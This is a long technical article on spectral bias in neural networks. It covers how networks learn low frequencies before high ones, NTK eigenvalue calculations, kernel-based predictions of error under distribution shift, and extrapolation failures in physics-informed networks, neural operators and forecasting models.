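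Rahaman and colleagues took MNIST images of two digits, labelled one digit 0 and the other 1, and added noise β sin(k‖x‖) to each label, where ‖x‖ is the length of the image's vector of pixel values. They trained a network on the noisy labels and measured its error on the clean ones. Low-frequency noise (small k) raised the lowest error the network reached during training. High-frequency noise hardly affected that minimum, even when β was large, because the network learned the digits before it learned the noise. The error on clean labels rose again later in training.

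Random label errors have a similar effect, since they give neighbouring images different labels and so add high frequencies. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, randomly changed half of the MNIST training labels. Accuracy on clean test images first rose steeply, then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels. This is one reason stopping training early often helps.

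### A learning speed for every mode

The order follows from a short calculation if the network is very wide. Take the squared-error loss L = ½ Σ_j (f(x_j) − y_j)² over the training examples. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the output at any input x, to first order, by

−η Σ_j K(x, x_j) (f(x_j) − y_j), where K(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x) · ∇_θ f(x′).

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is large when the parameter changes that raise the output at x′ also raise it at x. In a very wide network, each parameter moves so little during training that K stays practically constant.

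Write e for the list of errors at the training inputs. Each step then turns e into e − ηKe, where K is now the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. Some patterns of error keep their shape under this operation, because Ke = λ_k e for some number λ_k. These patterns are the eigenvectors of the table, and with unlimited data they become eigenfunctions, the network's modes. Each step multiplies the error in mode k by 1 − ηλ_k, so after t steps the remaining fraction is

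(1 − ηλ_k)^t ≈ exp(−ηλ_k t).

Any error is a sum of modes, each of which shrinks at its own rate. Reducing a mode's error to 5 percent of its starting value takes ln(20)/(ηλ_k), or about 3/(ηλ_k), steps, where η is the learning rate and λ_k is the mode's eigenvalue. A mode with half the eigenvalue takes twice as long to learn. Cao, Fang and colleagues prove in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) that the error splits up this way during training in networks with far more parameters than examples.

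Nothing so far involves frequency. It comes in through the eigenvalues, which Basri and colleagues calculated for inputs spread evenly around a circle and a network with one hidden ReLU layer. In that case the kernel depends only on the angle θ between two inputs:

K(θ) = (1 + cos θ)(π − |θ|) / 4π.

Because the kernel looks the same from every point of the circle, its modes are the waves cos(kθ) and sin(kθ). Their eigenvalues are λ₁ = 1/π² + 1/8, λ_k = 1/(π²k²) for odd k ≥ 3, and λ_k = (k² + 1)/(π²(k² − 1)²) for even k. The odd and even formulas give nearly the same values when k is large. The eigenvalues fall off as 1/k² because K has a corner at θ = 0, which comes from the kink in ReLU, and the frequency components of a function with a corner fall off at that rate.

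| Frequency k | Eigenvalue λ_k | Learning time, compared with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.226 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0563 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.0113 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.00104 | 217 |
| 30 | 0.000113 | 2,004 |

Frequency 10 takes 217 times as long to learn as frequency 1. The 1/k² rule alone would give a ratio of about 100, but the extra 1/8 makes frequency 1 unusually fast. The rule holds between frequencies 3 and 30, where the ratio is 100.

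Basri and colleagues then measured learning times by training networks on one wave at a time until the error had fallen to 5 percent. The times grew with frequency k as k^1.94 in a network with one hidden layer, k^1.94 in one with five, and k^2.11 in one with ten layers and shortcut connections between them. These exponents are all close to the theory's value of 2, even though the theory assumes a single, extremely wide layer. The predicted ratios between learning times are less dependable. In another of their examples, a network trained on a sum of waves with frequencies 4 and 14 matched the slower wave after 50 passes through the data and the full sum after about 22,000. That is a ratio of about 440, compared with about 15 from the eigenvalues. The second fit may have had to be closer than the first, which could explain some of the gap, but I would not rely on the formula for exact training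 times.

Learning time rises more steeply with frequency when inputs have more coordinates. On an ordinary sphere, where each input has three coordinates, the measured time to learn frequency k grew as k^2.87 in a shallow network and k^3.13 in a deep one. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) shows that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d coordinates, the eigenvalues of a network with one hidden layer fall as k^(−d), and those of deeper networks fall no faster. With ten coordinates, doubling the frequency multiplies the learning time by 2^10, or about a thousand. The rule applies only above some frequency that depends on d, and photographs are far from evenly spread, so setting d to 3,072, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, would give a meaningless result.

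The same calculation shows that some networks can't learn certain frequencies, however long they train. If the units have no added constants, each computes ReLU(w·x), where w·x is a cosine wave around the circle. Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, the first term contributes only frequency 1 and the second only even frequencies, so no sum of these units contains odd frequencies above 1. Basri and colleagues fitted such a network to 51 points of cos(3θ) by adjusting its output weights. The network passed through every point by combining even frequencies, but swung wildly between the points.

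### Networks that are not extremely wide

*Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the network is very wide. It splits the loss into parts below and above a cut-off frequency q, and proves that the part above accounts for at most C/q^m of the rate at which the loss changes, for some constant C. The power m depends on how smooth the activation function is. With tanh, m can be arbitrarily large if the target and the density of the data are also smooth. With ReLU, m can only be 1, and the bound holds only for the initial stage of training with squared error, because the theorems for the middle and final stages require a smoother activation.

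The proof assumes that the weights stay bounded and covers the target only on a bounded region. It also does not specify C. If C is 50 and m is 1, the bound is trivially true for every cut-off up to 50. So the theorem shows that, for a wide range of networks, sufficiently high frequencies contribute little to learning at any moment, but it does not imply that a network learns frequency 3 before frequency 5.

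Not all iterative methods capture low frequencies first. Xu and colleagues (2019) solved the one-dimensional Poisson equation from physics with a network and with the classical Jacobi method, which repeatedly recomputes the value at each grid point from its neighbours. The solution contained several frequencies, and the network captured the low ones first while the Jacobi method captured the high ones first. Training the network for a while and then handing its output to the Jacobi method was faster than using either alone, as one would expect when each method starts with the frequencies the other captures late.

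### Architecture or gradient descent?

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Neural Redshift* that the bias toward smooth functions comes from a network's architecture rather than from gradient descent, which theorists have credited for it. They gave untrained networks random weights, computed each network's output on a grid of two-dimensional inputs, and took the output's average frequency, weighted by the strength of each component. Nearly all the ReLU networks produced low-frequency functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, the frequency rose sharply as the networks got deeper or the weights larger. Two other measures of complexity, based on polynomial degree and on how well the outputs compress, closely agreed with the first.

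Multiplying the weights and constants of a ReLU layer by ten makes its output ten times as large without changing its shape, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Multiplying a tanh unit's weight by ten instead raises the function's frequency, because the unit climbs from −1 to 1 in a tenth of the distance. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, removes the effect of weight size. Width doesn't affect the frequency, but connections that skip layers lower it, and multiplying internal signals by one another, as the attention layers of language models do, raises it.

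Teney and colleagues also built a network out of waves, with equal weight on all frequencies, to show that the preference is optional. With random weights, its functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but they found it practically useless because it has no tendency to interpolate sensibly between training examples. Among more ordinary networks, those with higher-frequency functions before training also tended to have them afterwards.

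I think the two accounts are more compatible than the argument between them suggests. K is built from the gradients of the network's output, so its eigenvalues depend on the architecture and the initial weights. Under gradient descent, those eigenvalues determine how fast the network learns each pattern. Gradient descent therefore learns smooth patterns first only if the architecture gives them larger eigenvalues. For example, in the network f(θ) = a₁cos θ + a₂cos 2θ + … + a₅₀cos 50θ, where only the coefficients are trained, the gradient with respect to a_k is cos(kθ). Every frequency has the same eigenvalue, so gradient descent learns frequency 50 as fast as frequency 1.

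The optimizer can also cancel the preference for smooth patterns. Preconditioned gradient descent rescales each step so that slow directions catch up with fast ones. Jiang et al. (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, describe it as training without the impediment of spectral bias, and use it to shorten the delay in grokking, where a network starts to generalize only long after it has fitted its training data. Some evidence still supports an explanation based on architecture alone. Teney and colleagues point to earlier work in which gradient-free searches found networks that generalize about as often as trained ones. Differences in learning speed cannot explain that result, but it makes sense if a large majority of weight settings produce smooth functions.

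### Large weights and changed inputs

Large initial weights can override the bias even when everything else is standard. Xu and colleagues trained the same tanh network twice on 600 points of a staircase between −1 and 1, drawing the initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 in one run and 10 in the other. Both runs fitted the training points well. On 1,200 test points from the same interval, the network with small initial weights was accurate, while the output of the other fluctuated strongly. That output had fluctuated before training, and fitting the training points did not require removing the fluctuations between them. The idle ReLU unit past π keeps its initial weights for the same reason, but in the tanh network the remaining effects of initialization lie inside the training region.

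This also shows how tanh networks can satisfy the theorem of Luo and colleagues and still start out with high frequencies. The constant C grows with the size of the weights, so larger weights raise the frequency at which the theorem begins to rule anything out.

Changing the inputs can reverse the order. If the network receives cos(10θ) and sin(10θ) instead of a point's ordinary coordinates, cos(10θ) is just the first input, so the network learns it as quickly as it would otherwise have learned cos θ. But the network can no longer represent cos θ, because angles 36 degrees apart produce identical inputs and must therefore get identical outputs.

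Rahaman and colleagues studied a milder version. They bent the interval from 0 to 1 into a closed curve in the plane, either a circle or a flower, and gave the network positions on the curve as inputs. The target was again a sum of ten waves, now with frequencies from 20 to 200 along the curve. On the circle, the network learned the low frequencies first, as usual, but this bias faded as they added petals to the flower. A point travelling along the flower moves in and out many times, so a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along the curve. Frequency therefore has to be measured over the inputs the network receives, and predicting what it will learn first requires specifying the input format as well as the target.

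### Function frequency in image classifiers

The smoothest network is not the most accurate. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) uses two methods to measure function frequency in modern image classifiers. The first extends the MNIST noise experiment to ten classes. The researchers moved some of the probability in each CIFAR-10 label from the correct class to the others, by an amount that oscillates with the image's norm (the length of its vector of pixel values), and recorded how readily a network fitted this pattern. Networks learned slow oscillations almost immediately but had not learned the fastest ones after 250 passes through the data. Larger networks learned high frequencies more readily.

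The second method needs no retraining. It blends one test image into another in 50 to 100 small steps, records the network's output at each step, and calculates what share of the output's variation is high-frequency. During training, this share fell between images of the same class and rose between images of different classes. The gap between the two was larger in more accurate networks.

A good classifier changes its answer sharply at the border between cats and trucks and hardly at all among cats. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that changes that raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to raise the function's frequency overall while lowering it near the examples of each class. This held for longer training, better architectures, more examples, stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and self-distillation (training a network on another network's outputs). Across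 ten architectures on ImageNet, more accurate networks tended to have a wider gap between their frequency along paths joining images of different classes and their frequency along paths joining images of the same class. Many networks also had higher frequencies within classes whose images vary a lot.

These results rule out low frequency as a general measure of how well a network will generalize. However, the method measures the network partly on inputs outside the support. For example, the midpoint of a path from a cat image to a truck image is an overlay of the two, which the training data does not contain. The network's behaviour on such inputs may be a poor guide to how it behaves on real photographs.

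Rahaman and colleagues looked for paths between images along which the network's answer never changes. For each CIFAR-10 class, they took 50 training images and 50 images of other things, altered so that the network mistook them for that class. They could connect every pair with such a path, and the paths were on average only 3 percent longer than straight lines. So the altered images belong to the same connected region as the real members of the class, rather than to small, isolated regions of their own. One would expect this of a function with few rapid changes.

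### Weaker modes in larger models

Modern language models are far too large for anyone to compute their kernels in full. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, found a cheaper measurement. They define a network's spectral position as

χ = Σ_k γ_k² p_k,

where p_k is the share of mode k in the sum of all eigenvalues and γ_k² is its share of the current loss gradient (roughly, of the error that remains). With two modes whose eigenvalue shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and an error split equally between them, χ is 0.5. Once the network has learned the strong mode, χ drops to 0.1. The sum equals a ratio of gradient sizes, which one can record during training for less than twice the usual cost.

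Researchers trained models of several sizes, using the architecture of the Llama 2 language models, on short stories and on predicting the next pixel of small images. Spectral position fell by orders of magnitude over training, so learning moved from strong modes to weak ones, as the theory predicts. It levelled off in small models but fell further in larger ones, which also reached lower losses. In image models, this ordering by size remained when the researchers held feature learning, or how much the internal representations change, constant across widths. That makes it less likely that differences in feature learning explain the ordering.

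The fixed-kernel theory gives only part of the explanation. Nikolaou and colleagues trained only the last layer of networks whose lower layers were either random or already trained. At every model size, the trained lower layers gave access to weaker modes than the random ones did. When the whole network was trained, the kernel also grew in overall size, which offset about one order of magnitude of the slowdown expected for weak modes. Neither effect can occur in a network whose kernel stays constant. It is still unclear why representations that change during training help in this way, and Nikolaou and colleagues propose experiments that would interfere with the modes directly.

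The study ranks modes by eigenvalue and does not measure their frequency. On the circle, ranking by frequency would give the same order. No one has established what a slow or fast wave would be for text, so a weak mode there could be a rare word, a long-range dependency or something with no simple description. The result supports the claim that larger models learn weaker patterns in their training data, but it does not identify those patterns.

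### New inputs from the same distribution

Most demonstrations of the order in which networks learn modes check it only at the training inputs. Bowman and Montúfar proved a theorem about spectral bias "outside the training set", which Montúfar (2024) summarises in lecture slides. The theorem bounds the distance, throughout training, between the output of a finite-width network trained on finitely many examples and the output of an ideal network with infinite width and unlimited data. The ideal network's modes shrink exactly as exp(−ηλ_k t), so when that distance is small, the real network learns its modes in nearly the same order on fresh inputs as well.

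The distance is a mean-square difference over the distribution that the examples come from, so inputs outside that distribution's support do not affect it. "Outside the training set" therefore means new inputs from the same distribution, such as a test image from the same collection, and the theorem does not cover extrapolation.

The update formula applies at every x, including points far from the data. But its result there depends on K(x, x_j), and the eigenvalues describe the kernel only where the training inputs are. Two kernels that agree across the training region have the same modes and learning speeds, but they can produce very different outputs outside it.

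### What the learning order predicts

Within the training region, spectral bias lets us predict both where a network will succeed and where it will fail. Suppose a very wide network of the kind Basri and colleagues analysed starts with an output of zero and trains on ten evenly spaced points around the circle, with cos(11θ) as the target. At those points cos(11θ) and cos θ have identical values, so both fit the data exactly. The trained network ends up with a mixture of all the waves that fit (frequencies 1, 9, 11, 19 and so on) in proportion to their eigenvalues, which is 98.5 percent cos θ and less than half a percent cos(11θ). This output would be almost perfect if the target were cos θ, but for cos(11θ) it is badly wrong between the points, and we can calculate the error before training starts. With 23 evenly spaced points, the two waves no longer coincide at the training points, and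 the network can slowly learn the right one.

Xu and colleagues predict more generally that a network will generalize badly, even between its training examples, if the target has a strong component that varies too fast for the spacing of the examples to reveal. Xu and colleagues (2019) use this to explain why networks do poorly on parity, the task of determining whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd. Changing any single bit flips the answer, so all of the target's variation is at the highest frequency. The preference for low frequencies also affects how networks fill gaps in the data. In one example by Basri and colleagues, a deep network bridged a gap with a slow wave instead of the more direct curve one might draw by hand, because the direct curve contains more high frequencies.

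Even these forecasts depend on an ordinary activation function, small initial weights and a known input format. They cover which parts of a target the network will learn late or get wrong between examples, but not how the function continues outside the range of the examples. A network trained between −π and π would learn the parts of the sine function in practically the same order as those of its Taylor polynomial, so the order does not help predict the network's output at 2π.

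Training data can leave much of a network's behavior undetermined. Rahaman and colleagues trained two networks, differing only in their random initial weights, to classify points on a flower-shaped curve with 20 petals, where the correct class alternates quickly along the curve. Both networks classified the points on the curve almost perfectly but gave different answers across much of the rest of the plane.

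## Predicting error when the mix of inputs or frequencies changes

When new inputs come from the training region but in different proportions, the density-ratio bound gives only an upper limit on the average error. For a very wide network, one can often calculate the error itself. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for this error from the network's modes, the patterns it learns at different speeds.

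The formula assumes covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and outputs does not (*Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift*, 2025). For example, night photographs may become more common, but the correct label for each photograph stays the same.

### The unlearned part of each mode

Kernel regression looks for a function with small squared errors on P training examples, and adds a penalty of strength r on complicated functions. With r close to zero and an initial output of zero, an extremely wide network ends its training at the same function. Write the target as a sum of modes, f = Σ a_k φ_k, where mode φ_k has eigenvalue λ_k and an average square of 1 over the training distribution. On average over possible training sets, the regression learns the fraction Pλ_k/(Pλ_k + κ) of mode k. The unlearned part is

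u_k = κ a_k / (Pλ_k + κ).

The threshold κ solves κ = r + κ Σ_k λ_k/(Pλ_k + κ). The regression learns mode k almost completely if Pλ_k is far above κ, and hardly at all if Pλ_k is far below it. More examples raise Pλ_k and lower κ.

Spectral bias therefore affects the number of examples needed to learn a wave, as well as the number of training steps. For the ReLU network on the circle, the eigenvalues are 0.226 at frequency 1 and 0.00104 at frequency 10. With just enough examples to learn half of the frequency-10 wave, κ = 0.00104P, and the unlearned fraction of the frequency-1 wave is 0.00104/(0.226 + 0.00104), or about half a percent.

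None of this involves the test inputs. They enter through the overlap matrix, whose entry O_jk is the average of φ_j(x)φ_k(x) over the test distribution. If the test distribution equals the training distribution, the diagonal entries are 1 and the others are 0. The expected squared error is the sum of two terms:

bias = Σ_jk O_jk u_j u_k

variance = (γ′/(1 − γ)) · (σ² + Σ_k u_k²).

The bias is the squared gap between the target and the average prediction, averaged over the test distribution. The variance arises because different random training sets give different fits. In the variance term, σ² is the variance of the noise in the training outputs, γ = P Σ_k λ_k²/(Pλ_k + κ)², and γ′ is the same sum with each term multiplied by O_kk.

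### A worked example on the circle

Suppose training inputs lie evenly around a circle, the modes are √2 cos(kθ), and only two of them have unlearned parts, 0.01 at k = 1 and 0.5 at k = 10. The average prediction then misses the target by √2(0.01 cos θ + 0.5 cos 10θ). The bias is the square of this error, averaged over the test inputs.

| Test inputs | O₁,₁ | O₁,₁₀ | O₁₀,₁₀ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
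| Even around the circle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.250 |
| All at θ = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.520 |
| All at θ = π/20 | 1.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Even from 0 to π/2 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.250 |

At θ = 0 both waves are at their peaks, so the bias is 2 × 0.51² = 0.520, about twice its value for evenly spread inputs. At θ = π/20 the unlearned fast wave crosses zero, and almost no bias remains. A shift in the inputs can therefore raise or lower the bias, depending on where the new inputs fall relative to the unlearned waves.

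Moving all the test inputs into a quarter of the circle barely changes the error, because the quarter still contains two and a half cycles of the fast wave. The density-ratio bound does not account for this. It allows an error of 1.0 because the test inputs are four times as dense in that quarter as the training inputs. If all the test inputs are at a single angle, the bound is infinite, even though the bias cannot exceed 0.520 anywhere on the circle.

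The variance adds the same amount to each of these figures, so the differences between them don't change. A kernel that depends only on angle has a matching sine mode with the same eigenvalue for every cosine mode, and 2cos²(kθ) + 2sin²(kθ) = 2 at every angle, so γ′ = γ for every test distribution. With γ = 0.5 and no noise, the variance adds 0.25 to every row, and moving the inputs from the whole circle to π/20 halves the total error instead of removing it.

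### Handwritten digits

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 8 and 9, with −1 and 1 as the target outputs. They kept the training distribution uniform over the images, then used gradient descent and ascent on the formula to find test probabilities that should lower and raise the error, respectively. Images that got high probability from one procedure tended to get low probability from the other.

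They then trained a depth-3 ReLU network with 2,000 units per layer, along with the matching kernel regression, on samples of various sizes. Over 35 trials, the measured errors closely followed the predicted curves for the uniform, helpful and harmful test distributions. This is strong evidence for the formula, because the predictions covered both the direction and the size of the change. But the shifts only changed how often each of the same 1,000 images appeared, so every test distribution stayed inside the support. Finding the coefficients a_k also required the labels of all 1,000 images, so the error could be predicted before training but not without those labels.

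If the test distribution is known in advance, one can choose the training distribution to suit it. Canatar and colleagues found that, with 30 training examples and test images drawn uniformly, training mostly on images near the centre of their class gave a lower error than uniform sampling. However, a training distribution that was best for a small sample could be worse than uniform sampling for a large one.

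When the training examples already exist, one can reweight them instead. *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* discusses weighted kernel regression, which usually multiplies each example's squared error by the density ratio. For the cats and dogs whose usual backgrounds reverse, photographs with unusual backgrounds would get a weight of 9 and the rest a weight of 1/9. Reweighting cannot make up for inputs that never appear in training, because there are no examples of them to reweight.

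### Where the kernel formula stops applying

The formula treats the kernel as fixed, so it describes networks that do not learn new features. A 2,000-unit network trained on two digits may come close to this. In the models that Nikolaou and colleagues trained, the kernel changed during training, so predictions from its initial eigenvalues would be wrong about which parts remain unlearned. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) gives exact formulas under covariate shift for random-feature regression, which trains only the output weights of a network with a finite number of random units. This removes the infinite-width assumption, but the features still do not change. Canatar and colleagues also acknowledge that their derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous.

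Outside the support, the formula needs a much stronger assumption. The definition of a mode extends it to any input x:

φ_k(x) = (1/λ_k) ∫ K(x, x′) φ_k(x′) p(x′) dx′,

where p is the training density. The formula assumes that the target continues as the same sum of these extended modes, and data from inside the support cannot confirm that.

Doubling every pixel value in a photograph illustrates the assumption. In a ReLU network without added constants, the output and the extended modes both double. Every entry of the overlap matrix therefore quadruples, and the formula predicts four times the squared error. This is correct if the target also doubles, but wrong if the target is a class label, which stays the same when the photograph gets brighter.

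Even if the target continues in the assumed way, small errors can become very large. A mode has an average square of 1 on the training inputs, but nothing limits its size elsewhere, and the division by λ_k can make a weak mode very large there. The sine and its Taylor polynomial differ by 0.0016 on the training window and by about 230 beyond it. If that difference were a mode, its diagonal entry in the overlap matrix would be (230/0.0016)², or about 20 billion.

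Canatar and colleagues give an example in which extrapolation succeeds but needs far more examples than interpolation. They used a kernel made of a fixed number of waves and a smooth periodic target that those waves can represent. Trained on a limited interval, the regression matched the target inside that interval with about one example per wave. Matching it outside took roughly 100 to 250 examples per wave, because some eigenvalues were almost zero on the narrow interval. For a linear target and a linear kernel, however, extrapolation is no harder than interpolation as long as the training inputs vary in every direction that matters. The squared error grows in proportion to the variance of the test inputs. If the training inputs do not vary in some direction, the regression never learns how the target depends on it, and more examples from the same distribution do not help.

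### When a solution's frequencies shift over time

Differential equations can be used to test what happens when the frequencies change. A physics-informed neural network takes a position and a time and outputs an estimate of a physical quantity, such as temperature. Its loss penalises errors in the known starting and boundary values, as well as the residual, which is the amount by which the output violates the equation at sampled points. The network can therefore learn a solution without solved examples.

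In *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023) trained physics-informed neural networks on times from 0 to 0.5 and tested them on times up to 1. The networks for all four equations had almost no error in the training window. Beyond that window, the network for the diffusion-reaction equation stayed close to the true solution even at t = 1, and the one for a plain diffusion equation also did well. The networks for Burgers' equation (a simple model of fluid flow) and the Allen–Cahn equation (a model of how materials separate into phases) had large errors. In all four cases, the error grew exponentially with time beyond the training window. Once a network fitted the training window, larger networks, longer training and more sampled points made little difference to the error beyond it.

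Given spectral bias, one might blame high frequencies, as earlier researchers had. The evidence is against this. Most of the error was in the low frequencies, partly because those are the strongest. Fesser and colleagues also built equations with the solution

u(x, t) = e^(−t) (sin x + sin(2x)/2 + … + sin(Kx)/K)

and found that sufficiently large networks continued it well even with K = 20. For Burgers' equation, networks with inputs designed to make high frequencies easier to learn had errors of 0.54 to 0.80 after the training window, compared with 0.53 for the standard network.

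The relative strengths of the frequencies changed in the difficult equations but not in the others. The solution above fades, but each frequency keeps the same share of the total. Burgers' equation creates new frequencies as time passes because it contains the product of u and its slope. Starting from u = −sin(πx), that product is (π/2) sin(2πx), a wave of twice the original frequency.

To measure such changes, Fesser and colleagues divide each frequency's strength by the total at that time to get its share, then compare the running totals of the shares at two times. Suppose frequencies 1, 2 and 3 have shares of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 at one time and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 later. The running totals are 0.8, 1 and 1 at the first time and 0.5, 0.8 and 1 at the second. They differ by 0.3, 0.2 and 0, which add up to a distance of 0.5. This is the Wasserstein–Fourier distance. To turn one set of shares into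 the other, each share moved is multiplied by the number of frequencies it moves across, and the distance is the smallest possible sum of these products. It is zero at all times for the two diffusion equations, and clearly above zero between early and late times for the other two.

The evidence covers only four main equations, so the distance may not be what causes the error. The easy solutions are also fixed shapes multiplied by e^(−t), which falls gently from 0.61 to 0.37 between t = 0.5 and t = 1. Fesser and colleagues found that faster fading raised the error even when the shares didn't change. A wave that travels without changing shape, such as sin(x − t), keeps the same frequency shares, so its distance is zero. But at any fixed position it is a sine in time, and the tanh network that Aguilar and colleagues trained failed to continue a sine. A shift in the shares is therefore a useful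 warning sign, but steady shares don't guarantee good extrapolation.

The extrapolation error fell when a network was trained first on Burgers' equations with three other viscosities and then, with all but its last layer frozen, on the new equation. The average reduction was 82 percent when the earlier training covered times up to 1, but that network had already been trained on similar solutions in the later period. When the earlier training stopped at 0.5, as the training on the new equation did, the reduction was 51 percent, which is the better estimate of what the method achieves for times that no training covered. Both versions fitted the training window less well than a network trained from scratch.

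### Unseen frequencies in neural operators

A neural operator maps one function to another, such as the initial shape of a vibrating string to its shape a second later. The theory of spectral bias concerns how rapidly a network's output changes with its input, whereas "high frequency" here describes the input function itself. The theory therefore doesn't directly predict how an operator will handle frequencies missing from its training data.

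Xie and Luo (2026), in *Frequency Bias and OOD Generalization in Neural Operators*, tested this on a wave equation whose wave speed varies from place to place. The operators predicted the wave's shape at a fixed later time from its initial shape and the wave speed. One was a Fourier Neural Operator, which splits signals into frequencies inside each layer, applies learned weights to a limited number of low ones, and converts the result back. Xie and Luo trained versions of it that kept 8, 16 or 32 frequencies, then tested them on initial shapes with higher frequencies than any in training and, separately, on wave speeds with a different smoothness.

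| Retained frequencies | Same distribution | Higher input frequencies | Different smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.21 | 1.30 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 1.36 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 0.24 | 1.47 | 0.06 |

These errors are relative to the size of the true solution, so an operator that always output zero would have an error of exactly 1. On higher input frequencies, the Fourier Neural Operator's error was above 1. The change in smoothness reduced its error to less than a third of the usual value, so this is another shift that helps.

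Retaining more frequencies did not help with the unseen ones. This makes sense because extra weights let an operator represent high frequencies but give it no information about how to transform them. For a given wave speed, the equation is linear in the initial shape, so the solution for a sum of waves is the sum of their solutions. But the solutions for low-frequency waves don't determine those for high-frequency waves unless one uses the equation itself.

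Xie and Luo attribute the failure largely to the architecture. They cite a DeepONet, a different operator that builds its output from learned functions of position, which was less accurate overall but whose error rose more gently at high frequencies. They used a single random seed and did not add high frequencies to the training data, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much of the failure comes from the architecture and how much from the missing data. The results do show that low error on the training distribution is a poor guide to error on new frequencies.

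### Splitting the error by frequency band

Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, chose an operator simple enough for exact error calculations. Their problem is the Poisson equation, which gives, for instance, the shape of a stretched membrane under a load f. Split f into waves with strengths f_i, where λ_i is now the eigenvalue of wave i in the equation and grows with the square of its frequency. The exact solution multiplies each strength by 1/λ_i. The learned operator multiplies it by h(λ_i) instead, where h is a polynomial fitted in training. The squared error in the slope of the solution is exactly

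Σ_i λ_i (1/λ_i − h(λ_i))² f_i².

Each term is the operator's mismatch on one wave, weighted by how much of that wave the input contains. Suppose the true multipliers for two waves are 0.25 at λ = 4 and 0.01 at λ = 100, and the operator has learned 0.24 and 0.03. For inputs of strength 1, the error is 0.02 if only the first wave is present, 0.2 if only the second is, and 0.14 if the input's energy (the sum of the f_i²) is split equally between them. The test inputs also determined how much each unlearned part counted in the calculation on the circle.

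Dong and Cheng trained on loads with frequencies up to 12 and first changed the mix of frequencies within that range. Multiplying the average strength of the loads by their average effective mismatch (the mismatch weighted by the frequencies present) gives almost exactly the average errors.

| Loads within the band | Strength | Effective mismatch | Product | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
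| Even mix | 0.229 | 0.177 | 0.0405 | 0.0405 |
| Mostly low frequencies | 0.075 | 0.069 | 0.0052 | 0.0052 |
| Mostly near the band's edge | 0.168 | 0.194 | 0.0327 | 0.0326 |

The correlation between predicted and measured errors was 1.000. This is expected, because the prediction is the exact error formula restricted to the band, and these loads had no components outside it. The calculation does not require the solution, as Dong and Cheng say, but it does require the true multiplier 1/λ_i, and anyone who knows 1/λ_i can multiply the load by it to get the solution directly.

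The result for frequencies outside the trained band is more useful. When the test loads also contained frequencies up to 28, the error correlated at only 0.314 with the predictor based on the trained band, but at 0.940 with the strength of the part of the load outside that band. Adding the two predictors together barely raised the higher correlation. Measuring the part outside the band requires only the new load and the range of frequencies used in training. A high correlation helps rank inputs by risk, but estimating the size of the error still requires some cases with known errors.

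A simpler predictor, the average frequency of the part of the load inside the band, had almost no correlation with the error (−0.10 to 0.02 in six test conditions, compared with 0.92 to 0.999 for the combined predictor). The average ignores the load's size and anything outside the band, both of which affect the error. Doubling a load doubles the error without changing the average, and adding a strong wave at frequency 28, which is outside the band, also leaves the average unchanged.

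### Frequency bias in forecasting models

Time-series forecasting models have a similar problem with fast components. Sun, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *FreIE*, measured the order in which mainstream long-term forecasting models learn frequency components and found that virtually all fit slow ones first. They propose a loss that takes frequency into account. But the learning order alone doesn't determine which components a trained model will miss.

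Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, traced some of these failures to patch size in time-series foundation models, which are large forecasters trained on many different series. Many of these models cut the input into patches of consecutive values and turn each patch into a single internal vector. In tests on signals made of a slow and a fast wave, a version of the Chronos-Bolt model with patches of 16 values largely missed the fast wave, while a version that used single values captured it much better.

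Yu and colleagues prove that, with large patches and random initial weights, patches of very different frequencies get nearly perpendicular internal vectors. In the trained model, the attention layers, which combine information from different patches, responded mainly to the low-frequency ones. They suggest this is because the low-frequency part of most training series contains the main trend and the high-frequency part is often noise.

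Whether the bias hurts therefore depends on whether the fast part of a new series is signal or noise. Yu and colleagues added random outliers to a sine wave. The version with single values forecast better without outliers, but larger patches helped when there were many, because they smoothed the outliers away. Someone who knows the patch size and can tell whether the fast part is signal or noise can predict which version will do better, though the series alone may not be enough to tell.

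### What one can measure before knowing the answer

An unlabeled sample of new inputs is enough to estimate the overlap matrix for a known kernel, or the strength of the frequencies outside the trained band. The Wasserstein–Fourier distance between early and late times is harder to use because it requires the solution at late times. Sometimes the equation alone shows whether the spectrum will shift, as when its solution is known to fade without changing shape. Otherwise, one could look for a shift within the training window, but a spectrum that is steady up to t = 0.5 could still change later.

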